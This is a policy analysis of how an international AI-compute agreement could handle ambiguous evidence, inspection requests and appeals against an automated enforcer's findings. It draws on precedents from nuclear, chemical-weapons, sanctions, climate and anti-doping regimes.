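Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the Board of Governors may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. The Board does not need proof that the state has diverted any. Before reporting the state, it must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

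The Board made such a finding about North Korea in April 1993. North Korea had declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so more than once. The agency asked to inspect two sites it thought held nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. The Board did not have to establish how much plutonium was missing or what anyone had done with it.

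A finding that inspectors cannot verify compliance can be correct even if the state has complied. Suppose inspectors cannot account for the material in ten states, and only one has diverted any. All ten findings would be true, but accusing all ten of diversion would be wrong in nine cases. Under the decision rule, a 10% probability of diversion justifies extra inspectors but not a shutdown.

Applied literally, the rule would also cover states that nobody suspects. The yearly test at a large reprocessing plant can never rule out the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, and at Tokai the IAEA could not do so for years. It therefore matters that the Board may report a state but does not have to. A rule for an AI enforcer would need to allow the same discretion, or the enforcer would flag every data center whose meters were too imprecise to rule out a small training run.

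*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could treat a state's refusal of an inspection as a sign of a substantive violation, or define it as a procedural violation in its own right. The procedural approach is safer because a refusal is easy to prove, and penalizing it doesn't require guessing what inspectors would have found.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and destroy them under international supervision. Iraq instead destroyed many of them secretly that summer and kept few usable records. It also hid its biological weapons program from inspectors until 1995. In November 2002 the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, which in effect required it to prove that the weapons no longer existed.

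UN inspectors returned that month and had carried out 731 inspections by March 2003, not counting the IAEA's. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy, and fewer than 20 empty chemical warheads. They found no stockpiles or active production of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program.

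The inspectors still had a long list of unresolved questions. Iraq said it had destroyed 8,500 liters of anthrax but offered no convincing evidence of this. One Iraqi document implied that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Council that it "must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", although he could not exclude the possibility. He estimated in March that resolving the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

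The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active program to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. American troops eventually found about 5,000 chemical munitions from before the Gulf War. Iraq's declarations had therefore been incomplete, but the new stockpiles that governments had warned of did not exist. Iraqi scientists also told American investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been too afraid to admit it.

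The burden of proof on Iraq was a reasonable basis for continued inspections. Iraq had broken its obligations and lied for years, and it knew far more about its weapons than anyone else. But the burden was a poor test of whether the weapons still existed, because Iraq could not produce records it had never kept. The missing chemical agent, much like material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, was a gap in the accounts. Officials who treated it as a hidden stockpile were assuming what inspectors had been sent to find out.

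Supporters of the invasion replied that Iraq was cooperating only because an army stood on its border, and that the army could not stay there indefinitely. That was a real drawback of waiting, and it might have justified a deadline or a smaller permanent force. But it did not make the weapons more likely to exist, and starting a war required far stronger proof than continuing inspections for a few more months.

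### Five responses to ambiguous evidence

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, leave proportionate responses to violations for later research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, goes further and lists five increasingly severe options for findings that neither clear a state nor convict it:

- **Requests for clarification**, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
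- **A focused investigation** of the suspected site, with more samples, interviews or analysts.
- **More intrusive verification**, which could end with inspectors reading the operator's code.
- **A precautionary pause** of some or all of the state's AI clusters, in extreme cases.
- **Partial penalties or threats**, to stop a state from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

Baker and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these options. The probabilities in the table come from the decision rule, again with a loss of 20 units for a missed violation and invented values for the loss from acting wrongly. The last column lists proposed requirements for what an AI enforcer must disclose to the accused state before each response.

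| Response | Loss if wrong | Threshold | Evidence to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 0.1 | 0.5% | The site, the dates, and what set off the alarm |
| Focused investigation | 1 | 5% | The sensor readings, the test's error rates, and the assumed base rate |
| More intrusive verification | 5 | 20% | The innocent explanations still open, and why milder checks cannot settle them |
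| Five-day pause | 10 | 33% | A second source of evidence, any equipment or software it shares with the first, and what would end the pause |
| Partial penalty | 60 | 75% | The full case, the estimated probability and its margin of error, and a reply to the state's explanation |

The thresholds for the milder steps are somewhat too low, because asking for clarification rarely prevents a violation by itself. If asking averts only a quarter of the loss on average, its threshold rises from 0.5% to 2%. An alarm with a 3% chance of being right would still justify asking.

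Disclosing evidence carries a risk, because a state that learns exactly which readings set off an alarm can design its next training run to avoid them. Sensor readings from its own data center reveal little, since it could have measured them itself, but an informant's name or an intercepted message reveals much more. Governments could show such evidence to a few experts whom both sides accept. If they won't show it to anyone outside their own intelligence services, they should not be able to use it to justify a penalty, though they could still use it to justify a question.

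Partial penalties need particular care when they rest on several ambiguous incidents. Suppose a state has had five such incidents, each 40% likely to be a violation. If the incidents are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one was a violation, which is enough for a partial penalty even though no single incident is. But if all five came from the same kind of summarizing job, they are either all violations or all innocent, and the probability is still 40%. An enforcer that added up incidents without checking for a common cause could penalize a state because an archive there often runs the same harmless job.

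Imposing a penalty only with some probability, as Baker and colleagues also suggest, does not lower the amount of proof required. A one-in-ten chance of a penalty cuts the expected harm to an innocent state by 90% and the deterrent to a guilty one by about as much, so the ratio of W to M stays about the same. Making the penalty smaller reduces the proof required only if the harm falls faster than the benefit. That might happen if, for example, an operator that lost a tenth of its chips could drop its least valuable work first.

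### Do high thresholds reward concealment?

If a penalty requires near certainty, a state that cheats has a strong reason to destroy the evidence. It can delete the job records, keep the estimated probability of a violation at about 60%, and avoid the penalty. A state that hid its cheating carefully would then be safer from penalties than an honest operator with untidy files.

Missing records can be evidence of a violation, but their weight depends heavily on how often compliant operators lose records. Suppose a violation is 10% likely before inspectors ask for the records, violators destroy their records half the time, and compliant operators lose theirs 5% of the time. Missing records then raise the probability of a violation to 53%, which is enough to justify a pause but not a partial penalty. If compliant operators lose their records 25% of the time, the probability rises only to 18%.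 Iraq showed that a government can have bad records for reasons unrelated to hidden weapons.

An agreement should also require less proof for measures that governments can reverse. A cheat who keeps the estimated probability of a violation at 60% would avoid the penalty but still face investigators and a pause, which may be enough to stop the training run. The agreement can also require states to keep records and penalize those that don't. But a state that has trained a forbidden model will still prefer to delete the files unless that penalty is nearly as large as the one for illegal training.

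When a reversible measure is available, the case for high thresholds for other responses is also stronger. Suppose a pause prevents 16 of the 20 units of loss, and a partial penalty prevents all 20. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the penalty requires a 75% probability of a violation. If the pause is also an option, the penalty requires 93%, because it prevents only 4 more units of loss than the pause but imposes 50 more on an innocent state.

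But switching the chips back on after a pause does not recover the lost computing time. At $2 per chip per hour, stopping the archive's 4,000 chips for five days would cost nearly $1 million, and stopping a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $24 million. If the loss grows by 2 units a day, a 30-day pause harms an innocent state as much as the partial penalty does and should require the same 75% threshold. A pause should therefore expire on a fixed date, and each extension should need stronger evidence than the one before. The sanctions on Iraq had no expiry date. The Security Council imposed them in 1990 and later tied their removal to proof of disarmament. They stayed in force until May 2003, almost 12 years after Iraq had destroyed most of the weapons.

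## Screening out frivolous and mistaken accusations

If governments needed only weak evidence to send inspectors, they could repeatedly send them to a rival that had done nothing wrong. Arms-control treaties therefore include filters meant to stop frivolous or mistaken requests before inspectors leave.

A *frivolous* request has no serious evidence behind it, such as a demand to inspect the archive's data center just because it is large. An *abusive* request serves a purpose other than checking compliance, such as copying the operator's technology or interrupting its business. An *honest mistake* is based on real evidence that has an innocent explanation, such as the archive's six days of flat power load. A request can be both abusive and well founded, because a government that wants to spy may also have good evidence.

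Mistaken accusations made in good faith should usually pass the screening, since an inspection may be the only way to find out that they are mistaken. But somebody has to judge the request before the inspection, when a guilty state and an innocent one will both call it baseless. If governments vote according to their alliances, they will protect a cheat that has many allies and let a rival harass an innocent state that has few.

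### Two ways to count votes

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single state can start a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. It has 12 hours to decide and needs a three-quarter majority of all its members, which is 31 of the 41 members set by *Article VIII*. The accuser and the accused cannot vote.

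The test-ban treaty has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members approve it within 96 hours, according to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), which reproduces the text. Again, the accuser and the accused can join the debate but not vote.

Some states negotiating the test-ban treaty wanted inspections to start automatically unless the council objected. Others wanted to require a vote in favor, in some cases by a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. Negotiators called these the "red light" and "green light" approaches, according to FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty that sets out the American view. They settled on requiring 30 votes in favor.

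The table applies both rules to the same council of 51, assuming that neither the accuser nor the accused is a member. Three quarters of 51 is 38.25, so the red-light rule needs 39 votes to stop an inspection.

| In favor | Against | Abstaining or absent | Green light (30 in favor to start) | Red light (39 against to stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 6 | Inspection | Inspection |
| 29 | 12 | 10 | No inspection | Inspection |
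| 10 | 38 | 3 | No inspection | Inspection |
| 5 | 42 | 4 | No inspection | No inspection |

In the second row, more than twice as many members support the inspection as oppose it, but the green-light rule still blocks it. In the third, the red-light rule allows an inspection although opponents outnumber supporters by almost four to one. Governments that would rather not offend anyone have a large influence on the result, because abstaining helps the accused under the green-light rule and the accuser under the red-light rule.

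A violator can block a green-light inspection if 22 of the 51 members decline to support it, but blocking a red-light inspection takes 39 votes against. An innocent state facing harassment needs the same numbers, so neither rule can protect it without also protecting the violator. The red-light rule seems better when an unnecessary inspection does much less harm than a missed violation, as in the earlier example, where the losses were 1 and 20 units. The rule is harder to defend if inspectors might learn valuable secrets.

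Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs the council's approval to start but then continues by default. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and they may then continue unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to stop them. They need a majority in favor to drill for radioactive samples or stay longer than 60 days. This is a sensible compromise, because each more intrusive step requires new approval but the inspected state's allies cannot end an inspection just by abstaining.

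### Evidence and clarification

An inspection request under the test-ban treaty must be based on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, technical information from a state's satellites and other sensors, or both. An informant's word alone would apparently not be enough. The accuser must also give the event's approximate place and time, the boundaries of the search area, and all the data behind the request. Some states opposed the use of national intelligence because only a few countries have advanced satellites, but the United States insisted on it.

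The Director-General checks whether the request is complete and helps the accuser fill any gaps, but does not judge whether the evidence is convincing. According to FAS, the technical staff are not even allowed to state a conclusion about whether a country complied. They therefore cannot reject a weak case, although they are best able to recognize one. Governments can vote to reject it, but they may vote for reasons other than the strength of the evidence.

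Both treaties encourage states to ask questions before they demand an inspection. The accused state has 48 hours to answer under the test-ban treaty and ten days under the chemical weapons treaty, which also requires it to explain how its answer resolves the concern. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the chemical weapons council to get more information, and the council can have experts examine the evidence.

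Neither treaty makes these questions a precondition for an inspection, because a guilty state could use them to stall. Some traces of a nuclear explosion soon fade, so when a state requests a test-ban inspection, the Director-General asks the accused state for an explanation while the council is already considering the request. The accused state has 72 hours to reply and the council has 96 hours to decide, so a prompt and convincing answer can still prevent the inspection.

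Private questions can clear up a mistake before it becomes a public accusation. In 1973 the United States thought the Soviet Union was building extra missile silos, which a new arms agreement prohibited. It raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a confidential body that the two governments had set up for such questions. The Soviet side replied that the silos were for launch-control equipment, and American intelligence eventually agreed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar commission. It would work best for structures that satellites can keep watching, as they could in this case, and less well for training runs, which may be over before the commission meets.

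### Managed access and penalties for abuse

Under *managed access*, the inspected state may hide unrelated secrets from the inspectors if it tries to demonstrate its compliance in another way. At a chemical plant, the state can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they pick at random. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site, though they can watch the exits and check departing vehicles in the meantime.

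These rules would work badly at a data center. The computers are the evidence, so logging them off would defeat the purpose of the inspection, and an operator could delete files or send them over a cable without anything passing through the gate. An AI agreement would need to preserve job records from the moment an inspection request arrives. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the recorded jobs on secure equipment and check the results without reading the documents.

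A violator can claim that whatever it wants to hide is a secret unrelated to the inspection. The test-ban treaty forbids this, but inspectors cannot always tell when such a claim is false. Their report has to describe how much access they received, so governments can at least see whether the state closed off one room or half the site.

A state that abuses the test-ban treaty's inspection procedure may have to pay for the preparations, and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections or sit on the council. The chemical weapons treaty is milder, requiring only that its council consider whether an abusive accuser should bear some of the costs. Neither treaty makes a state liable for these penalties just because inspectors found nothing. That is reasonable, because a state that had to pay for every honest mistake would request inspections only when it was almost certain, and a careful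 violator would rarely leave that much evidence.

### Why states rarely ask

States have hardly ever used the more confrontational procedures.

| Procedure | How it starts | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, chemical weapons | One state's request, unless the council stops it | None in the first 28 years |
| On-site inspection, test ban | 30 votes in favor | None, because the treaty is not in force |
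| Special inspection, IAEA | The agency's request, beyond routine inspections | Romania in 1992, at its own invitation; North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| Complementary access, IAEA | The agency's request, often with 24 hours' notice | More than 100 a year |
| Written questions, chemical weapons | One state's request | Occasional, as when 45 states questioned Russia in 2021 about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny |

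No state has requested a challenge inspection, probably because of the risks of making the request. The voting rule cannot be the reason, since it strongly favors the accuser. A request amounts to a public accusation, the accused may retaliate with a request of its own, and the accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its information. If a guilty state cleans up the site before the inspectors enter, it can present their failure to find evidence as proof of innocence. States may also have had few suspicions that they could not handle through other channels, although it is impossible to tell from the record how often that was so.

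The OPCW still has to be ready for a challenge inspection. Member states asked its staff in 2003 to maintain a high standard of readiness, and the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) is a recent report to the council on the subject.

On April 14, 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria without first seeking a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested one instead. The argument is persuasive for one target, a research center at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had seen no prohibited activity in 2017. Russia could not have vetoed the request, because stopping it would have taken 31 votes. But the three governments also wanted to deter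 further attacks, which an inspection might not have done, and Syria would have had several days to remove evidence.

Complementary access has a better record because the IAEA can ask for it without accusing anyone. It is available in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, observes that the agency investigates suspect sites far more often under these protocols, where the political threshold for doing so is much lower. This is a good reason to inspect some AI data centers at random. The archive's operator could then receive inspectors without coming under suspicion, and a government could increase random visits when it was uneasy about a rival.

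### The voyage of the Yinhe

In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride is useful for making both mustard gas and nerve agents. Both also have civilian uses, for example in dyes and pesticides. China replied that it had investigated and found neither on board.

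The United States did not accept this. American ships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, which waited in international waters for about three weeks because it could not dock in the Gulf as planned. The Chemical Weapons Convention was open for signature but not yet in force, so the governments had to improvise an inspection. Saudi officials carried it out at the port of Dammam, with Chinese representatives present and American experts advising. On September 4 the three sides signed a statement saying that neither chemical was on the ship.

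The inspection established what the ship was carrying, but not what caused the error. The intelligence might have been invented, about another ship, or about a shipment that was later canceled. Even if the inspectors had found the chemicals, they could not have learned from the containers whether the buyer wanted them for weapons.

American officials said they had acted in good faith on information from several sources, all of which had been wrong. They refused China's demands for an apology and compensation. If the accusation was an honest mistake, the penalties in today's treaties would not have applied to it. A fixed procedure could still have helped, because inspectors might have opened the containers within days and the ship would not have spent weeks at sea.

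The affair also damaged trust. Chinese commentators still cite it as an example of American bullying, and many repeat a story that the United States cut off the ship's GPS signal. The story has little public evidence behind it, but it has become a popular explanation of why China built its own navigation satellites. This history would give China reason to resist an AI agreement that relied on American intelligence or let Washington switch off Chinese chips.

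### Who could veto an inspection under the draft AI agreement

Scher and colleagues modeled the challenge inspections in their draft on those of the chemical weapons treaty but changed the voting rule. In the latest text, an inspection requires "credible information" and the consensus of the Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Article X makes no exception for a council member that is the suspect. Either government could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centers or an ally's.

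*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes a different version with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and eight votes would be enough to approve an inspection.

| | Latest text | 15-member version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of an inspection | Consensus of the United States and China | Majority of 15 |
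| Can one government block it by its vote? | Yes, either of the two | No |
| Inspectors | The accuser and the accused must both approve them | The accuser and the accused must both approve them |
| Access | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Limit | 20 a year in each party's territory | 20 a year in each party's territory |

The accused gets a second chance to obstruct when inspectors need its approval. Both versions provide for lists of approved inspectors, which reduce this risk if the parties agree on the names in advance. Neither version's articles on inspections and disputes penalize abusive requests.

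Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that it can act faster and reflects who leads in AI. They also expect the United States and China to rely on their own intelligence. The two governments might well refuse to join an agreement that let eight other countries send inspectors into their data centers. The drawback of the smaller council is that inspections would work mainly against states that neither government wanted to protect.

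If China vetoed an inspection, the suspicion would remain, and the United States could still bomb the site as a "Protective Action", which needs no prior approval. If the council's later review also required consensus, the United States could then veto any criticism of the attack. Such a procedure would make it easier to bomb a data center than to inspect it, when bombing should be harder.

Barring the accuser and the accused from voting, as the chemical weapons rule does, would leave nobody to vote on a two-member council. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, is a better model. It gave each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at declared bases, without any vote. The United States and China could each have a similar allowance for data centers. Neither could then veto an inspection of itself, and both would have a reason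 to save their inspections for serious concerns.

### When a machine makes the requests

Automated requests could overcome governments' reluctance to ask for inspections, as Andersson Sundén and her coauthors hope, but the number of requests would then be a problem. The workload classifier from the earlier example raises 316 alarms for every 10,000 workloads, and only 10 of those alarms are true. The test-ban treaty does not oblige a state to accept two inspections at once. Under a similar rule, checking all 316 alarms in one country, one at a time, would take 52 years if each inspection took 60 days.

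The draft agreement allows 20 inspections a year. If inspectors chose at random among the 316 alarms, they would reach an average of 0.6 of the ten violations. Suppose that written questions first cleared nine-tenths of the false alarms and no violators. About 41 alarms would remain, and 20 inspections would then reach about five violations. In practice, the questions would also clear some violators, so the gain would be smaller, but asking first would still make much better use of the inspectors.

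**Duplicate claims.** An enforcer that checked the archive's job every hour for six days could raise 144 alarms about it, which should produce only one request. If a software update sets off alarms at 300 data centers, the enforcer should send one inquiry about the update before it accuses 300 operators. But one of those operators could start a forbidden run on the day of the update to hide it among the false alarms. If inspectors visited 20 of the 300 sites at random, they would have only a 7% chance of finding it. The enforcer should therefore merge only alarms that the update fully explains, and keep asking about sites where the network traffic or the amount of computing still looks wrong.

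**Evidence packages.** Each request should come with enough material for an outside expert to reproduce the alarm. For the archive, that would include the original meter readings, a record of who had handled them, the version of the software that analyzed them, and the innocent explanations already checked. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on evidence before the International Criminal Court, lists missing originals, inconsistent metadata and a broken chain of custody among the concrete reasons to doubt a digital file. It also argues that the possibility of faking videos is not enough on its own. An accused state should likewise have to identify a problem with the readings, not just point out that sensors can be hacked.

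A quota on requests forces the enforcer to rank its alarms, but a state could exploit it by running many permitted jobs that look like training, to use up the year's inspections before the real violation begins. It is safer to limit only physical visits, allow any reasonable number of written questions, and reserve some visits for late in the year. Cutting the quota whenever inspections find nothing would be a mistake, because most alarms will be false if the agreement deters cheating.

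The existing penalties are designed for states, which can lose money, a vote or a seat, so they cannot be applied to software. Although software has no motive, the people who run it may have one. A government that supplied false data, or pressed for a very low alarm threshold against one rival, would be using the software to abuse the procedure.

One solution is to require a government or a named official to adopt each request and answer for it. But an official who received hundreds of requests a month would probably sign whatever the software produced. The organization that runs the enforcer should therefore also be responsible, and should have to suspend any detection rule that keeps causing the same error. The archive's first alarm would be an honest mistake. But if the operator had shown its contract and job records, and the enforcer requested another inspection of the same job a month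 later on the same evidence, the second request would be frivolous.

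## Appeals, reversal and compensation

Even careful screening and high thresholds will let some false findings through, so an innocent state or operator needs a way to overturn them. An appeal can do this only if it adds something the original decision lacked, such as new evidence, a different judge or more time.

### What an appeal needs

Suppose an AI enforcer has shut down the archive's data center for illegal training. To have a fair chance of reversing the decision, the operator needs:

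- notice of the accusation, the penalty and the way to appeal, which must reach someone who will read it
- access to the evidence, including the meter readings and the test's error rates
- a decision-maker who did not make the finding and does not answer to the accuser
- a deadline for the decision as well as for the appeal
- a rule on *suspensive effect*, meaning whether an appeal pauses the penalty until somebody decides it
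- a remedy, such as a restart, compensation and a public correction

A gap in appeals, reversal or compensation can make the other two useless. Most people who appealed against Michigan's automated fraud findings won, but many others never got proper notice and missed the deadline to appeal.

An appeal should bring in data that the first decision did not use. Rerunning the same model is cheaper, but it repeats any error the model makes consistently. Suppose a model has produced 100 false findings. In 80 of them it misclassified a flat power load as training, and it would do so every time. In the other 20 its output varies, and a second run is right half the time. Rerunning the model on the same readings corrects 10 findings, while a person who has the job records and is right 90% of the time corrects 90. The rerun also harms the remaining 90 operators, who now have two findings against them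 although the second adds almost no evidence. Using another company's model may not solve the problem, because it may make similar mistakes.

### Secret evidence against Yassin Kadi

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. The European Union then froze his assets, as the Security Council required of all UN members. Neither body showed him any evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze, partly for that reason, but left it in force for three months to give the EU time to fix its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi the UN committee's summary of its reasons for listing him, considered his reply and listed him again.

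Kadi challenged the second listing too. The EU's lower court ruled in 2010 that the summary did not adequately protect his right to defend himself, according to EU Monitor's *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010). The European Court of Justice reached the same result for different reasons in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013). It accepted the summary as a statement of reasons, but compared each allegation with Kadi's reply and found no evidence for any of them. European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that the Commission could not have supplied any evidence, because it had only the UN summary.

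Under the Kadi ruling, governments may keep their evidence secret, but judges will then disregard any allegation that the disclosed material does not support. This protects people against false findings, but it does not establish whether a particular finding was false. The judges never saw any intelligence UN members had on Kadi, so they could not say that it was wrong.

A company that issues chip licenses could end up in the Commission's position. If an international council ordered it to stop renewing the archive's licenses and sent only a one-page summary, the company would have nothing to show a court. The order should include the evidence behind it, or the operator should be able to appeal directly to a body that can demand that evidence.

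Kadi won his second case nine months after the UN committee removed him from its own list, and almost 12 years after the EU first froze his assets. His lawyers, Carter-Ruck, say in *Kadi II ECJ confirms annulment of Mr Kadi’s EU listing* that the two rulings mean the EU never validly listed him.

### The UN Ombudsperson

In December 2009, after Kadi's first victory, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers the Islamic State. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information, interviews the petitioner, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep them or a member refers the case to the Security Council. The default therefore favors the petitioner, unlike in the snapback procedure for Iran,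 where it favored the sanctions.

Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, reports that the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests and denying 31. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is good reason to list the person now, so someone who was rightly listed can be removed after leaving al-Qaeda. People with weak cases may also be less likely to apply, so the 70% grant rate is not a measure of how many listings were mistakes. The totals in United Nations (2021) were 65 granted and 23 denied, so the committee granted only 6 of the next 14 requests. Fourteen cases are too few to show whether the process has become stricter.

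The Ombudsperson can read classified evidence only if governments provide it. By September 2024 the office had 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information. In the two cases it completed in the preceding six months, seven governments did not answer its requests. Others have given an opinion on a case without any evidence. In 2021 one government said it would prevent the Ombudsperson from meeting a petitioner in person, so the two spoke by video.

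Malanjum also wants the office to be more independent and suspects that many listed people do not know it exists. Nobody filed a new petition in the six months before his report. Sanctions stay in force while he reviews a petition, and people on most other UN sanctions lists cannot use his office. Its current mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

An AI agreement could give a similar role to the jointly accepted experts who examine its secret evidence. If those experts also followed the Kadi ruling and disregarded any allegation not supported by evidence, an accuser could not defeat an appeal by not replying.

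### Croatia's appeal under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialized countries, has one of the few working systems for penalizing states that break a treaty. Expert teams check each country's figures, and a ten-member enforcement branch decides whether the country has complied. A country can appeal to the conference of all the parties, which normally meets once a year, but it must argue that the branch denied it due process, not just that the branch got the facts or the rules wrong. The decision stands during the appeal. Overriding it takes a three-quarters majority, and even then the case goes back to the enforcement branch.

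Croatia tested this procedure after adding 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to its emissions for 1990, the year on which its limit was based. The addition would have allowed it to emit almost 17 million tonnes more over the five years from 2008. Croatia relied on an earlier decision under the parent climate convention, which allowed the addition because power plants elsewhere in Yugoslavia had supplied some of its electricity in 1990. The enforcement branch held in November 2009 that the Kyoto rules did not allow it. The branch declared Croatia in non-compliance, demanded a plan to fix the problem within three months, and barred it from the protocol's carbon markets, according to IISD (2011).

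Croatia appealed in January 2010. The parties did not settle the appeal at their meeting that year, and Croatia withdrew it in 2011, according to UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011). Croatia dropped its objections to the experts' calculation in its plan for returning to compliance, according to Climate Case Chart's *Non-compliance procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*. The enforcement branch restored Croatia's access to the markets on February 8, 2012, more than two years after the penalty began.

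Nobody ruled on the appeal, so the case doesn't establish whether Croatia was right, but it does show a weakness in the procedure. Croatia disputed which rule governed the calculation, but had to present this as a complaint about due process. Dropping the argument was also a surer way back into the markets than continuing the appeal. An innocent operator might likewise confess if an appeal took months and a confession would let it restart its chips in a week.

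Limiting appeals to procedure makes sense in some systems, because a conference of governments is badly placed to recalculate emissions and a full second hearing would give every violator more time. The limit suits a system whose first decision is reliable on the facts. If an enforcer's errors come mostly from misread sensors, an appeal that covers only procedure will miss nearly all of them.

### A skier challenges the threshold

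Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier, overturned a doping penalty by challenging the test's alarm threshold. He gave blood in January 2011 and tested positive for human growth hormone. The body makes several forms of this hormone, while the injected drug contains only one. The test measures the ratio of that form to the others, and an unusually high ratio suggests an injection.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had set a threshold, which it calls a *decision limit*, for each of the two test kits. A violation required both of an athlete's blood samples to exceed both limits.

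| | First kit | Second kit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in 2011 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Veerpalu's A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| Veerpalu's B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Revised limit, 2014 | 1.84 | 1.91 |

The International Ski Federation banned Veerpalu for three years. Its doping panel said it could not review a method that WADA had approved. Veerpalu appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which reviewed the method and overturned the ban in March 2013.

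WADA claimed that one in 10,000 clean athletes would exceed its limits and be falsely flagged. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* describes three problems with the evidence for this claim.

The samples were too small. WADA had estimated separate limits for white and African men and adopted the higher ones, which came from the African group. This was meant to protect athletes, but it meant that the limits were based on only 45 people for the first kit and 48 for the second. A group of 45 has less than a 1% chance of including any of the rare people WADA was trying to allow for. WADA therefore fitted a curve to the 45 ratios and extended it far beyond them. Even if the curve had the right shape, a sample of that size would leave the limit uncertain by about 0.4 standard deviations. A limit too low by that amount would produce a false alarm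 in about one test in 2,100, nearly five times the promised rate.

WADA had also removed some results from two later studies that it used to check the limits, including high ratios that it considered suspicious. Including athletes who had doped would push the limit too high, but removing high values because they look like doping makes such values appear rare among clean athletes. The arbitrators could not tell which samples WADA had removed or whether it had been right to remove them.

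The third problem was that WADA had used a lognormal curve for the first study but a gamma curve for the two later ones, because the lognormal no longer fitted. The arbitrators thought that keeping the lognormal curve would have produced significantly higher limits. They learned of the change only six months after the hearing, in the ski federation's answers to a second round of questions. Fischer and Berry write in *Statisticians Introduce Science to International Doping Agency* that the disclosure came after Fischer had received the data and shown that the lognormal curve did not fit. Both worked for Veerpalu's side, but the award confirms that the disclosure was late. Without access to the data, the challenge would probably have failed.

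The ruling did not clear Veerpalu of doping. The arbitrators found the test itself reliable and rejected his arguments about hard training and the handling of his blood. They noted "many factors" suggesting that he had taken the hormone. They concluded that the federation had not proved the limits reliable to their "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof in doping cases, but they did not find that the limits were wrong.

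WADA published new limits in 2014, based on work by two independent teams of statisticians (WADA, 2014). All four of Veerpalu's results exceed them, so the corrected test would also have counted against him. He later received a two-year ban for helping other athletes dope in 2016 and 2019, but that is not evidence of what was in his own blood in 2011.

In 2014, the same court banned the cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz for eight years, treating Veerpalu's result as borderline. Its press release, *Eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz*, says that the Veerpalu ruling had not undermined the limits as such. The distinction is reasonable because a small error in a threshold matters most to people just above it. An operator appealing against an AI enforcer should likewise learn how far its score was above the threshold and how uncertain the threshold was.

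### Ten days to decide

Veerpalu waited 25 months from the start of his ban for a decision, but the operator of an idle data center could not wait nearly that long. Below is a proposed timetable for appealing a shutdown. The losses are again based on each chip earning $2 an hour.

| Time since shutdown | Step | Loss with 4,000 chips | Loss with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | The enforcer sends its reasons, and inspectors copy and seal the job records | none | none |
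| 12 hours | The operator receives the readings, the software version and the error rates | $96,000 | $2.4 million |
| 24 hours | The operator appeals and asks to restart | $192,000 | $4.8 million |
| 48 hours | A judge on call decides whether the chips may run during the appeal | $384,000 | $9.6 million |
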